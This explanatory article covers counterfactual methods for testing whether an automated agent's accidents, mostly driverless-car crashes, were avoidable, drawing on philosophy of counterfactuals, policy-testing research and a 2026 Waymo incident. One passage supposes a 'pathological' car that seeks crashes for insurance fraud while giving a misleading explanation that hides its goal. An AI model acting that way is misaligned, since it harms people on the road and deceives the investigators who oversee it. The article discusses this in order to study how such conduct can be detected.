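# Counterfactual case comparison for judging whether an agent's accident was avoidable and its decisions consistent

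## Accidents, policies and counterfactual cases

Counterfactual case comparison is a way of examining an accident that involves an automated agent, a program that chooses actions by itself, such as the software of a driverless car. The investigator compares what happened with what could have happened and reasons from the differences. Suppose a driverless car is approaching a crosswalk. A truck parked nearby hides part of the pavement, and cold weather has made the road slippery, so the brakes work less well than usual. A pedestrian steps out from behind the truck and the car hits her. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) presents a computer model of a very similar accident, and most of the details below come from that model.

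An investigator can ask whether the car could have avoided the collision and whether its decisions here are consistent with those it makes in similar cases. Suppose the same car, on the same ice, stops in time for a pedestrian who steps out from behind the truck but hits one who crosses in plain view. The clear view makes the task no harder, so the two decisions are inconsistent, whether or not the car could have avoided the collision.

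Whether an agent's accident was avoidable and whether its decisions are consistent are separate questions. A car that had no chance of stopping this time may still brake erratically across a hundred similar scenes. Another car may consistently pass parked trucks too fast, and so cause an accident that a slower approach would have prevented.

### The street as a Markov decision process

To compare cases, the investigator needs a description of the street exact enough that she can change one thing and keep the rest fixed. The usual choice is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a transition function P.

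A state describes the street at one moment. In the model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, it contains the car's position and speed, the pedestrian's position, and features that stay fixed throughout the scene, such as how slippery the road is and whether the truck blocks the view. The car's speed is a whole number from 0 to 5 metres per second. The car can take three actions, which are to brake, accelerate or coast. The transition function P(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. Braking reduces the speed by 1 or 2 metres per second on dry road, but may not reduce it at all on the slippery stretch. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

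The transition probabilities also cover the pedestrian's movements. At each step she moves a metre in some direction or stands still, and she tends to use the crosswalk and keep clear of the car. The model therefore treats her as a random part of the car's surroundings. Cano Córdoba and colleagues defend this by arguing that, for a single agent, it makes no difference whether other people's moves come from elaborate plans or random events, provided the probabilities are accurate. That condition is hard to meet on a real street. The whole model has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions, which is small enough for a computer to calculate exact collision probabilities.

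A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The car's policy might include "brake whenever a pedestrian is within 15 metres", but few policies today are written by hand. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes the common alternative, reinforcement learning. The designer adds rewards to the decision process, such as points for progress along the road and a penalty for a collision, and the program learns by trial and error a policy that collects a high total. This total, called the return, is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network.

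A policy acting from a starting state produces a run, which is the full sequence of alternating states and actions. The starting state and its run make up a case. The failure condition, φ, formally describes the outcome the car should avoid. Cano Córdoba and colleagues define a collision as the coordinates of the car and the pedestrian coming within 5 metres of each other, so a pass at 4 metres counts as a collision. Under a narrower condition, the same run might contain no failure.

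A simulator is a program that runs such a model. It takes a state and an action and draws the next state at random according to the transition probabilities. A number called the seed fixes the draws, so the same seed produces the same run.

A test of avoidability compares different policies from the same starting state, while a test of consistency compares one policy's decisions across different states. To illustrate avoidability, suppose that the car has two chances to brake before it reaches the pedestrian, that the tyres grip with probability 0.6 each time, and that one grip is enough to stop short. A policy that brakes both times hits her with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A policy that coasts first and then brakes hits her with probability 0.4. If the car was following the second policy, the accident was avoidable in the sense that another permitted policy would have made it less probable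 from the same state.

### What would have happened

A comparison of this sort ends in a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Such claims differ from ordinary "if" sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the difference with a pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination, and a similar pair can be made for a traffic accident. Someone who finds a pedestrian lying beside fresh tyre marks will accept "if this car didn't hit her, another one did", but has no reason to accept "if this car hadn't hit her, another one would have".

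It is hard to say which facts a counterfactual should hold fixed when it changes one of them. Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1947 with the example of an unstruck match. Someone who says "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that there was oxygen and that the match was dry, but not that the match stayed unlit, though that was also a fact. Goodman found no way to choose which facts to keep without relying on further counterfactuals. Similarly, an investigator who says "if the car had braked sooner, it would have stopped" keeps the ice and the truck fixed but not the car's final position, and should be able to explain why.

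David Lewis's 1973 answer relies on how closely other possible worlds resemble the actual one. His opening example, cited in Arregui's *Counterfactuals* (2025), is that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. This is a claim about situations in which kangaroos lack tails and which otherwise resemble ours as closely as that allows. More generally, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some possible world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. (It is also trivially true when A is impossible.) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), a close world typically matches actual history until just before the change, departs from it through one small breach of the laws of nature, and then follows those laws. For the car, this means the same street up to the moment the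 pedestrian appeared, a brake that comes on half a second sooner, and ordinary physics after that. Lewis also rules out reasoning backwards, such as arguing that earlier braking would have required a clear view and that the truck would therefore have been somewhere else. Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, objects to both "the most" and "similar" in the phrase "the most similar worlds".

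In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl (2013) replaces similarity between worlds with an operation on a model. The model has background variables U, whose values are set outside the model, and further variables V, each with an equation that determines its value from the other variables. To find out what would have happened had X been x, one replaces the equation for X with X = x, keeps every other equation and solves for the outcome. In the street example, X is the car's action at one moment and its equation is the policy. The intervention replaces the policy's output with "brake" and leaves the ice and the truck unchanged. Where the background is uncertain, the calculation takes three steps. Abduction updates the probabilities of U given what actually happened, action replaces the equation, and prediction computes the outcome in the altered model. Pearl grants that the procedure can be restated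 in terms of Lewis's worlds, provided that worlds with the same history count as equally similar and probability is divided among them in proportion to what each had before. But he treats the mechanisms as basic and any ranking of worlds as derived from them.

The invented figures show why abduction matters. Suppose the car coasted at the first moment, braked at the second and hit the pedestrian. The collision is evidence that the tyres did not grip at the second moment. If the car had also braked at the first moment, it would have hit her only if the tyres failed then too, which has probability 0.4 if the two moments are independent. Before the accident, the probability of a collision when braking at both moments was 0.16. If a single sheet of ice lay under the car at both moments, so that the tyres would grip at both or at neither, the probability given the actual collision is 1. The verdict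 on this accident therefore depends on an assumption about the ice, and the collision alone is not enough to tell whether that assumption is right.

In a simulator the investigator can settle the matter, because the ice is part of the program and the same seed reproduces the same random draws. Real events can't be rerun this way. Pearl describes the same obstacle in medicine, where no experiment can measure what fraction of recovered patients would have stayed ill without the treatment, since no patient can both take it and not take it. The counterfactual for a crash on a public road is therefore only as good as the model of the road.

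### Avoidability, causation, fault and intention

Showing that a car could have avoided an accident does not show that the car caused it or is to blame for it. An agent can also cause an outcome that it could not have avoided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two assassins who agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing this, holds his fire. The first assassin could not have saved the dictator, because the second would have fired instead, but the first assassin's shot still caused the death.

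Fault depends on what someone ought to have done. If a gardener doesn't water the flowers and they die, their death depends on his omission. It depends equally on the Queen's omission, since she could also have watered them, but nobody blames her. Similarly, a car that passed every parked vehicle at walking pace would avoid many collisions, but that doesn't settle whether a car has to drive that way. Deciding which policies are "permitted" already answers part of that question. Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude any policy that stops the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because a car could otherwise avoid hitting anyone by never moving. The exclusion is sensible, but it is a judgement about reasonable driving rather than a fact of physics.

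The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes how on 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica struck a nine-year-old who had come out between stopped vehicles. She reported minor injuries. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo put the speed at contact below 6 mph and claimed, from its own model, that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison concerns braking once the child was in view. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an inquiry by the regulator, NHTSA, into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. Waymo's figure could be right without settling whether the car was cautious enough,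 because a more cautious car might have approached at a lower speed.

Whether an agent intended an accident is a separate question from whether it could have avoided it. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a driverless car that enters an intersection without the right of way after detecting another car's right-turn signal. The other car goes straight on and they crash. A reasonable car might have done this, since human drivers commonly rely on such signals. An impatient car with no regard for the risk might have done the same, as might a pathological car that looks for chances to crash without flagrantly breaking traffic law, perhaps for insurance fraud. All three could have avoided the collision by waiting, but only the pathological car was trying to cause it, and the law would probably treat its makers very differently.

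### Why a learned policy needs such tests

In some older programs, engineers in the "belief, desire, intention" tradition listed an agent's goals explicitly in its code. Cano Córdoba and colleagues note that an investigator can read these goals directly, so there is no need to infer them from comparisons. A neural network policy has no such list. It uses a large number of numerical parameters to turn a state into an action, and Gajcin and Dusparic point out that the reasons for any one decision are hard to recover from them. Even with a complete copy of the network, an investigator can't tell by inspecting it whether the car braked late because of the ice, the truck or something irrelevant in the image.

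The intersection crash shows how little a system's own explanation in words could settle. Judson and colleagues observe that the reasonable car and the pathological car would give the same explanation, that going straight was unlikely to cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. Coming from the pathological car, this is misleading because it leaves out what the goal was. A verbal explanation can also be outright false, since nothing guarantees that the process that produces it tracks the process that controlled the brakes. The two cars differ in how they behave in other cases, for example when the other car at the intersection is not signalling a turn.

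An investigator can rerun a driving policy on the same state as often as she likes, with or without the truck. As Judson and colleagues note, a court cannot replay a human driver's actual thought process and has to reconstruct it from the facts. To rerun the policy, the investigator needs the version of the software that was driving at the time and a record of what its sensors registered. For anything beyond the next action, she also needs a model of how others on the street would have responded.

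## Showing that a better course of action existed

A collision may have been unavoidable, so it does not by itself show that a policy chose badly. Traffic can close in on a car too fast for any driver to escape, and a falling two-legged robot soon reaches a point where no movement can restore its balance. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) observe in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* that earlier testing methods looked for situations in which the failure condition φ came true and counted each one against the agent. That makes sense only if a well-designed agent could always have avoided φ.

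Their own definition compares the policy with the best that any policy could do. Let P_φ(π, s) be the probability that a run of policy π from state s meets the failure condition, and let P∗_φ(s) be the lowest such probability that any policy achieves from s. Then s is a fault of π if

P_φ(π, s) > P∗_φ(s).

Testers also call such a state a bug. A fault in this technical sense means that the agent did worse than the best available policy would have, which does not establish who is to blame.

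In the earlier example of the car with two chances to brake, P∗ is 0.16, which the car achieves by braking both times. Coasting first raises the probability to 0.4, so the starting state is a fault of any policy that does so, even though 60% of its runs end well. The car that brakes both times still hits her in about one run in six, and none of those collisions counts as a fault. (Eniser and colleagues also define a fault for a single run with the seed fixed, as a quicker but less reliable substitute.)

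Much of the theory comes from classical planning, where every action has one certain outcome and a cost. The agent might be a truck that has to deliver parcels, and a plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For a policy π and a state s, c_π(s) is the total cost of the actions that π takes from s to the goal, or infinity if it never gets there. The cost of the cheapest plan from s is h∗(s), or infinity if there is none. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) defines s as a fault of π if c_π(s) > h∗(s).

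A qualitative fault is a state from which the policy never reaches the goal, although some plan does. A quantitative fault is a state from which the policy reaches the goal less efficiently than the best plan would, as when the truck uses 12 units of fuel on a round that needs 10. An avoidable accident resembles a qualitative fault because the policy's run meets φ and another policy's run from the same state does not.

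A fault at s means something goes wrong somewhere after s, and the action at s may be harmless. Steinmetz and colleagues give an example that amounts to two rooms, each with one door to the exit and one to the other room, with no penalty for moving. A policy that always takes the connecting door goes back and forth forever. Taking that door once would be fine if the policy then left through the exit door in the next room, so neither decision is wrong on its own. Similarly, showing that a car could have avoided a crash does not identify the decision it should have made differently.

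### The starting moment and the permitted alternatives

Suppose a driverless car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². At speed v it covers 0.5v metres before braking and v²/(2 × 5) metres while braking. At 10 m/s the car needs 5 + 10 = 15 metres to stop, and at 8 m/s it needs 4 + 6.4 = 10.4 metres.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck, 12 metres ahead of the car. At 10 m/s, the car can't brake in time and hits her at about 5.5 m/s, so if the comparison starts when she appears, no way of braking avoids the crash. At 8 m/s, the car would have stopped 1.6 metres short of her. Slowing from 10 to 8 m/s takes less than half a second, so if the comparison starts one second earlier, as the car approaches the truck, another policy avoids the crash. The Santa Monica collision raised the same question of when the comparison should start.

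The verdict also depends on which actions the alternative policies may include. If the car can brake at 8 m/s², it can stop from 10 m/s in 11.25 metres, so the crash was avoidable even after the pedestrian appeared. If it can swerve into an empty lane, it may not need to stop. The alternatives must also use only information that the car could have sensed. This rules out a policy that slows down only when someone is standing behind the truck, but allows one that passes every parked truck at 8 m/s. A claim that an accident was avoidable is therefore incomplete without the starting moment and the permitted alternatives.

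*ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of driving systems, places an object in the path of a recorded drive. It marks the crash as unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² along the recorded path prevents it. Unavoidable crashes occur only when the look-ahead time is half a second, and then they make up 22% of the samples in one dataset and 28% in another.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses a language model to generate collisions in a driving simulator, uses a looser rule. It labels a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly beforehand, the car had 5 metres of space to the side or more than v²/(2a) + 1.5 metres ahead, where v is the car's speed and a is 6.5 m/s². The formula allows no time for reaction. At 10 m/s it gives about 9.2 metres, so the rule would count the crash at 12 metres as avoidable. The rule also doesn't use an alternative run, so it counts empty road as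 room to stop even if another vehicle is about to enter it. In the same test setup, it labelled 40% of collisions avoidable for the simulator's built-in autopilot and 84% for a learned controller, so the share depends on the controller as well as the traffic scenes.

Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, simulate what would have happened if a car had driven differently before a crash. Their simulated car crosses an intersection under the control of a planner, a program that here sets the car's acceleration using a formula with three adjustable settings. After a collision, they rewind the simulation by two seconds, a figure they take from research on human reaction times, and let the other cars respond to the tested car's new behavior. They keep the rewind short because a longer one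 could change the car's whole approach to the scene. They try up to 100 other combinations of settings and, if none avoids the crash, switch the car to a separate collision-avoidance policy.

In one scene, an oncoming car turns across the tested car's path. Simulating this scene 15,000 times with varied traffic produced 153 collisions. Other settings of the same planner avoided 75 of them, and the separate policy avoided another 63. So 49% of the collisions were avoidable by changing only the planner's settings, and 90% were avoidable if a different kind of policy could also take over.

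Nishiyama and colleagues label the remaining 15 collisions unavoidable, along with 80 of the 235 in a scene where another car crosses from the side. In some collisions with this label, the other car had left its course and driven straight at the tested car. But the label means only that one rough policy failed with all 100 combinations of settings. At each step, the policy sampled 30 actions and took the one with the lowest estimated risk, assuming the car would act at random afterward. A better policy or a longer rewind might have avoided some of the 80.

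A policy that avoids a particular crash may still drive worse overall. In one crash the car in front stopped on a bend, and the tested car braked and then accelerated into it, because its planner ignored vehicles outside a narrow angle ahead. A wider angle should have prevented this crash but might have made the car drive worse elsewhere. The definition of a fault compares policies from a single state, so an alternative can satisfy it without being better in general.

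Other researchers have tried to make these choices less arbitrary. Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues, in *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, identify the safe paths that remain open from several starting times, so an investigator can see when the last one disappeared. Calò, Arcaini and colleagues, in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, search simultaneously for a collision and a configuration of the driving system that avoids it. The combined search found more avoidable collisions than searching for the collision first, because the initial search could settle on crashes too severe for any configuration to avoid. In 2026, Tran, Riviere and colleagues, in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, complained that existing studies still lacked a principled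 way to separate avoidable from unavoidable collisions, and proposed benchmarks that separate them formally.

### Why the proof has to be a better run

When the model is small enough, a computer can calculate P∗ exactly. A state that already meets φ has the value 1. For any other state,

P∗_φ(s) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × P∗_φ(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The calculation works backwards. At the last chance to brake, braking leads to a collision with probability 0.4 and coasting with probability 1, so the lowest value is 0.4. At the chance before that, braking gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and coasting gives 0.4, so the lowest value is 0.16. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) uses this kind of calculation, called probabilistic model checking, to find the best probability over all policies within a given number of steps.

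The method works for a street model with 120,000 states, but each added feature multiplies the number of states. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million states, and forty give about a trillion.

Classical planning has the same difficulty. To decide whether c_π(s) > h∗(s), a program must determine whether any plan has a lower cost than the policy's own. If none does, the policy's plan is optimal, so a program that always answered correctly would be doing the work of an optimal planner. As Steinmetz and colleagues point out, learning a policy makes most sense for tasks where such planning is infeasible, so the exact check is infeasible where testers most need it. Steinmetz and colleagues instead use test oracles that confirm some faults and miss others.

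Estimates of h∗ might be enough. Planning researchers have developed many optimistic bounds, which are costs that no plan can go below. For a delivery truck, one such bound is the straight-line distance to its last stop. A pessimistic bound is a cost that the lowest-cost plan can't exceed, usually because someone has found a plan with that cost. If h(s) is an optimistic bound and H(s) a pessimistic one, then h(s) ≤ h∗(s) ≤ H(s).

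Suppose the truck's policy has a cost of 12. Finding an actual plan with a cost of 10 shows a fault, and the policy's excess cost is then at least 2. An optimistic bound of 7 isn't enough to show a fault, because the best plan might still have a cost of 12. In general, if H(s) < c_π(s), then s is a fault, and the policy's excess cost is at least c_π(s) − H(s).

Steinmetz and colleagues also considered whether optimistic bounds might help when the tester compares two states. Suppose the policy's cost rises more from state s₀ to state s than the cheapest cost can have risen. Then the policy has lost ground and s must be a fault. The cheapest cost can have risen by at most H(s) − h(s₀), so the optimistic bound at s₀ seems to contribute something. The condition is

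c_π(s) − c_π(s₀) > H(s) − h(s₀).

But c_π(s₀) is at least h(s₀), since no plan costs less than an optimistic bound. So c_π(s) > H(s), which confirms the fault without looking at s₀. They prove that the other way of combining such bounds across two states fails for a similar reason. Confirming a fault from bounds therefore always requires showing that something better than the policy exists. The result doesn't cover other kinds of information, such as knowing that one state is at least as easy as another. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of information in oracles that compare states.

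Optimistic bounds can show the opposite, that no better course of action existed. If the optimistic bound equals the policy's cost, no plan has a lower cost. If the bound is infinite, no plan exists and the failure was unavoidable. The stopping distance in the braking example is also an optimistic bound, because it is the shortest distance in which any use of the brakes could stop the car. It is 15 metres, which is more than the 12 available, so there is no need to test other braking policies.

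### Policies from the same training run

One of the oracles that Steinmetz and colleagues built searches for a better run by replacing the policy's first actions. It tries every sequence of up to two actions from the test state and then hands control back to the policy. If the policy does better after one of these sequences than when it controls the run from the start, the test state is a fault.

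*Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) compares a policy π with other policies from the same training run. Training a neural network produces many intermediate versions, so a tester who keeps them has alternatives without extra training. If one of these versions, π′, reaches the goal from s at a lower cost than π, then h∗(s) must also be lower than c_π(s), and s is a fault of π. The tester doesn't need to know h∗(s), and can stop running π′ as soon as its cost reaches c_π(s).

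Running large networks is slow, so Sievers and colleagues ran at most five policies on each test state. They drew these from 20 policies, out of a set of 240, that had ranked well on separate tasks, and started with those that had exposed faults most often so far.

An alternative policy π′ may be unable to reach the goal from s and still do better than π from some later state. Suppose the truck's round under π costs 12, with 7 incurred before a certain state and 5 after it. If π′ can finish from that state at a cost of 3, then following π to that state and π′ afterwards costs 10. The starting state is therefore a fault, even if π′ could not have reached the goal from there by itself.

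The general argument runs backwards along the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ of the policy's run. Suppose sⱼ is a fault, and let c(a) be the cost of the action a that led to it from sⱼ₋₁. Then

h∗(sⱼ₋₁) ≤ h∗(sⱼ) + c(a) < c_π(sⱼ) + c(a) = c_π(sⱼ₋₁),

so sⱼ₋₁ is a fault as well, and so is every state before it. Sievers and colleagues therefore start checking at the end of the run, where the alternative runs tend to be shorter, and flag all the earlier states as soon as they find one fault. The same reasoning applies to the car. If it could have avoided a crash from two seconds before impact, it could have avoided it from five seconds before, by driving exactly as it did for the first three.

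They tested the method on ten standard planning problems, or domains. The table below shows the share of failures that each oracle confirmed as avoidable in the eight domains where the tested policy failed from at least some of the test states. The combined oracle supplements the policy comparison with state comparison and a search for better plans.

| Domain | Failed test states | Confirmed by policy comparison | Confirmed by combined oracle |
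|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 65 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Transport | 282 | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Rovers | 1,956 | 44.1% | 99.2% |
| Blocksworld | 675 | 35.4% | 75.0% |
| Sokoban | 3,076 | 6.1% | 73.2% |
| Floortile | 2,569 | 9.3% | 9.6% |
| Spanner | 611 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Childsnack | 2,493 | 2.8% | 3.2% |

When the policy reached the goal, the combined oracle found a more efficient plan for 18% to 80% of the test states, depending on the domain.

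Each percentage in the table depends on how many of the failures were avoidable and how well the oracle confirms that they were. In Transport, trucks can always drive back and unload, so every state has a plan and every failure is avoidable, which means a rate of 99.3% is close to complete. Every failure in Blocksworld is also avoidable, because an agent can always take the stacks of blocks apart and start again, but the combined oracle confirmed only 75% of them and missed the other quarter.

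The Childsnack results are harder to interpret. The agent makes sandwiches for a group of children, some of whom can't eat gluten. If it has already used the gluten-free bread on the wrong sandwiches, nothing it does will feed everyone. Many of the 2,493 failures may have been unavoidable from the states where the tests began. Sievers and colleagues had no exact check to compare with, so 3.2% is only a lower limit on the avoidable share.

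Exact checks show that low figures like this can have very different causes. Steinmetz and colleagues hand-wrote programs that decide whether a state has a plan in three domains where an agent can get irreversibly stuck. Of the states from which their policies failed, only 4.6% had a plan in Floortile, 1.1% in a variant of Blocksworld and none in Spanner. A tester who only counted failures would have blamed the policy for all of them, even though almost all began in states with no plan. In VisitAll, by contrast, where a robot has to visit every cell of a grid, every state has a plan. All the failures there were avoidable, but the oracle that looks two actions ahead confirmed only 19.8% of them.

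The oracles are one-sided. A single better run shows that a better course existed, but to show that a failure was unavoidable, the tester has to rule out every permitted course, and no number of unsuccessful attempts does that. Failed attempts by policies from one training run are especially weak evidence that a failure was unavoidable, since the policies share a network design and training tasks and may well share blind spots. They do differ somewhat: in Childsnack, the tested policy solved 42 of 60 tasks from their normal starting states, and it and nine others from the same run solved 53 between them.

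The choice of challenger matters outside planning too. *Learning from the Test* (2026) trains challenger agents to expose suboptimal decisions by a reinforcement-learning agent. In MountainCar, a game in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, a challenger trained with one method exposed 3,752 such cases on average, while a challenger trained with another exposed 1,243, so the number of faults found depends partly on the challenger.

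### Separating agent errors from impossible tasks

An independent search doesn't share the agent's blind spots. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that generates thousands of tasks in a simulated environment and gives each one to both the agent and a search program. The search program can take the same actions as the agent, but it learns what they do by trying them in the simulator instead of using the agent's model of the world. If it finds a safe way to the goal and the agent fails, AIProbe records an agent error. If it concludes that no safe way exists, AIProbe records an environment error, meaning that the task was impossible.

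In one environment, the agent has to reach a goal on a grid without stepping on lava. Of 10,000 randomly generated tasks, about 6,815 were impossible on average. An agent with a correct model of the grid solved all the others, so all its failures were unavoidable. When Mehta and colleagues removed the lava from the agent's description of each state, the agent also failed about 2,138 of the 3,185 solvable tasks.

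Those extra failures count as agent errors, although an agent that can't detect lava could not have reliably avoided it by choosing better actions. The search program found safe routes because it could observe which steps led into lava. The test therefore allows comparison with policies that have better information than the agent had, and "agent error" includes failures caused by a missing sensor as well as those caused by a bad decision.

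The lava grid is small enough to search thoroughly. As a check, Mehta and colleagues ran a breadth-first search, which tries all short sequences of actions before any longer ones, on 10,000 tasks. It found the same numbers of possible and impossible tasks as AIProbe's search. The results differed widely in Flappy Bird, a game where a bird must fly through gaps between pipes. With a limit of 30 minutes per task, AIProbe's search found a solution for 1,472 tasks, classified 817 as impossible and ran out of time on 7,711. Breadth-first search classified only 20 as impossible and ran out of time on 8,569.

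The solutions that AIProbe found in Flappy Bird still prove that those tasks were possible. Its verdicts of impossibility are less certain, because its main search samples sequences of actions and can miss a solution. Mehta and colleagues use breadth-first search to verify that a task is impossible, but in Flappy Bird that search rarely finished within the time limit. A task on which it ran out of time can't be classed as either possible or impossible.

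AIProbe gives no verdicts on the roughly 7,880 of 10,000 tasks that the agent failed in BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. The search works only when each action has a fixed outcome, and the simulator's physics engine can produce slightly different results from the same actions. In such an environment, one successful run doesn't prove that a better policy existed, because the run may have been lucky. The tester has to estimate P_φ for both policies from repeated runs, as Eniser and colleagues do. For the car with two chances to brake, ten runs of each policy might produce four collisions for one and two for the other, a difference that could easily be chance. A thousand runs of each would produce about 400 and 160, which would leave little doubt that the second policy collides less often.

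## What to change and what to hold fixed in the comparison

To find out whether a parked truck contributed to a crash, an investigator can delete it from the scene and run the car's policy again. She then has to decide whether the car still arrives at the same speed, whether the pedestrian still steps out at the same moment and whether the tyres still slip, and each of these choices can change the verdict.

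### The history before the chosen moment

Judson and colleagues require the comparison case to match the recorded one at every moment before a chosen time, t*. This "non-backtracking" condition is a formal version of Lewis's rule against reasoning backwards, and it means the investigator doesn't have to replay the street's whole history under changed conditions. At t* she may arrange the scene as she likes, even if the car's program could not produce the jump from the moment before.

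The rule is weaker than it seems because the investigator chooses t*. If she sets t* at the first moment of the recording, there is no earlier history to preserve, so any case satisfies the rule. Judson and colleagues expect her to choose t* based on her own understanding of which decisions were critical.

Keeping the past fixed can also favour one side. Suppose the car always slows down for parked trucks and passed this one at 8 m/s. If the investigator deletes the truck at t* but keeps the earlier history, the car approaches an open crosswalk at 8 m/s. With the braking figures used earlier, it can stop for a pedestrian 12 metres ahead. But if the truck had never been there, the car would have arrived at 10 m/s and hit her. The comparison shows how the car responds to a clear view at 8 m/s, but not that the car is safe on streets without trucks.

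Judson and colleagues also hold the surroundings fixed after t*, while the program makes its decision. They ask what the car would have tried to do, which is enough to test consistency and doesn't require a model of other road users. A test of avoidability has to follow the case to its end, so the investigator needs further assumptions about how other people would react and what chance events would occur.

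### Choosing which features to vary

The most direct way to build comparison cases is to have an expert ask questions. Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest asking what would have happened if the car had driven slower, if the pedestrian had been visible earlier or if the road had been in a different condition. Each question becomes a run in the model. This is a lot of work for the expert, and her choice of questions can influence the verdict. An expert for the injured pedestrian will probably ask about the car's speed, and one for the manufacturer will probably ask about the ice.

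A program can do part of the work if the expert first sorts the state variables. She marks some as integral to the accident, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, and others as peripheral, such as the positions of people behind the car. Peripheral variables keep their recorded values. For each integral variable with recorded value xᵢ, she sets a limit εᵢ, and the program picks values yᵢ that satisfy |xᵢ − yᵢ| < εᵢ. In Cano Córdoba and colleagues' model, for instance, the slippery stretch begins 20 metres along the road in the recorded case and anywhere from 10 to 30 metres along it in the comparison cases.

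The width of the range can determine the result. Suppose the car hits the pedestrian whenever the ice begins before the 25-metre mark. If the program draws the ice's starting point evenly between 10 and 30 metres, the car fails in 75% of the cases. It fails in all of them if the range is 18 to 22 metres, and in 37.5% if the range is 10 to 50 metres, although the car is the same. Drawing evenly also gives rare road conditions as much weight as common ones.

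Sorting the variables carries a different risk, because a neural network may respond to features that no expert would consider relevant. If the car brakes late whenever there are people on the pavement behind it, an investigator who has marked those people as peripheral will never discover the pattern.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues also keep only the comparison runs that end in a collision. This suits their purpose of examining how the car's decisions relate to collisions. But it leaves out runs in which similar conditions did not lead to a collision, so nobody could use the resulting cases to estimate how often such conditions lead to an accident.

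If the model comes with a distance between states, nobody has to sort the variables. The program accepts any run in which each state lies within some distance η of the corresponding recorded state. The choice of distance determines which cases count as similar, and its effect is harder to notice than that of a list of ranges. Suppose a state lists the car's position in metres and the truck's presence as 0 or 1. By ordinary straight-line distance, removing the truck is as large a change as moving the car one metre, or only one centimetre if the position is given in centimetres.

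Bisimulation distances avoid this dependence on units. Roughly, two states are close if each action brings similar rewards in both and leads, with similar probabilities, to states that are themselves close. If the truck blocks the car's view but has no effect on how anyone moves, the scenes with and without it have a distance of zero, because every action has the same consequences in both. But two scenes in which the car is 14 and 15 metres from the pedestrian may have a large bisimulation distance if the car needs 15 metres to stop. Cano Córdoba and colleagues warn that these distances take a lot of computation and that it is hard to explain why two states are a given distance apart. That could be a serious drawback for an investigator who has to defend her comparison cases in court.

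Judson and colleagues considered limiting how far the altered state could differ from the recorded one, but thought it might be extremely difficult to define a distance that captures the relevant features of large programs and complex social situations. They instead trust the investigator to specify the right cases.

### Impossible and unfamiliar cases

A comparison case can be impossible even if each of its values is plausible. The pedestrian may stand anywhere on the pavement and the truck may be parked anywhere along it, but a program that varies the two positions separately will sometimes put her inside the truck. An edit can also make the case inconsistent. If the investigator makes the road dry in the model but gives the network the original camera image, the network still receives an image of an icy road.

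Cano Córdoba and colleagues remove some impossible cases by requiring that, for every step of the run, some action had a nonzero probability of producing it. This condition is fairly weak because it doesn't test whether the opening scene could have arisen or whether the car's policy would have chosen that action. Suppose the car braked on ice and its speed stayed the same. If the investigator makes the road dry but keeps the recorded speeds, braking can no longer explain them, because in this model it always slows a moving car on a dry road. But coasting can, so the run passes the test even if the policy would have braked.

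A case can also be possible but unlike anything in the policy's training. A network trained on summer streets will still output an action when given an image of snow, but that action may be close to arbitrary. Eniser and colleagues note that testers need to take care that the learned policy generalises to a changed problem when it differs radically from the original.

How much a failure in an unfamiliar case matters depends on whether the agent could meet that case in use. If the car will drive in winter, a bad decision in snow is a real defect. If the scene exists only because the investigator edited one variable and forgot another, the car's decision there, good or bad, reveals almost nothing about the accident.

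### The same seed with another action

An investigator who changes only the car's action must still decide how to treat the chance events that follow. In a simulator, the obvious choice is to keep the same random seed. Eniser and colleagues reset the seed immediately before each run, so that the next state depends only on the current state, the action and the number of steps so far. They say a policy has a "seed-bug", or seed-specific fault, if it fails from a state under a given seed while some other policy succeeds from the same state under the same seed.

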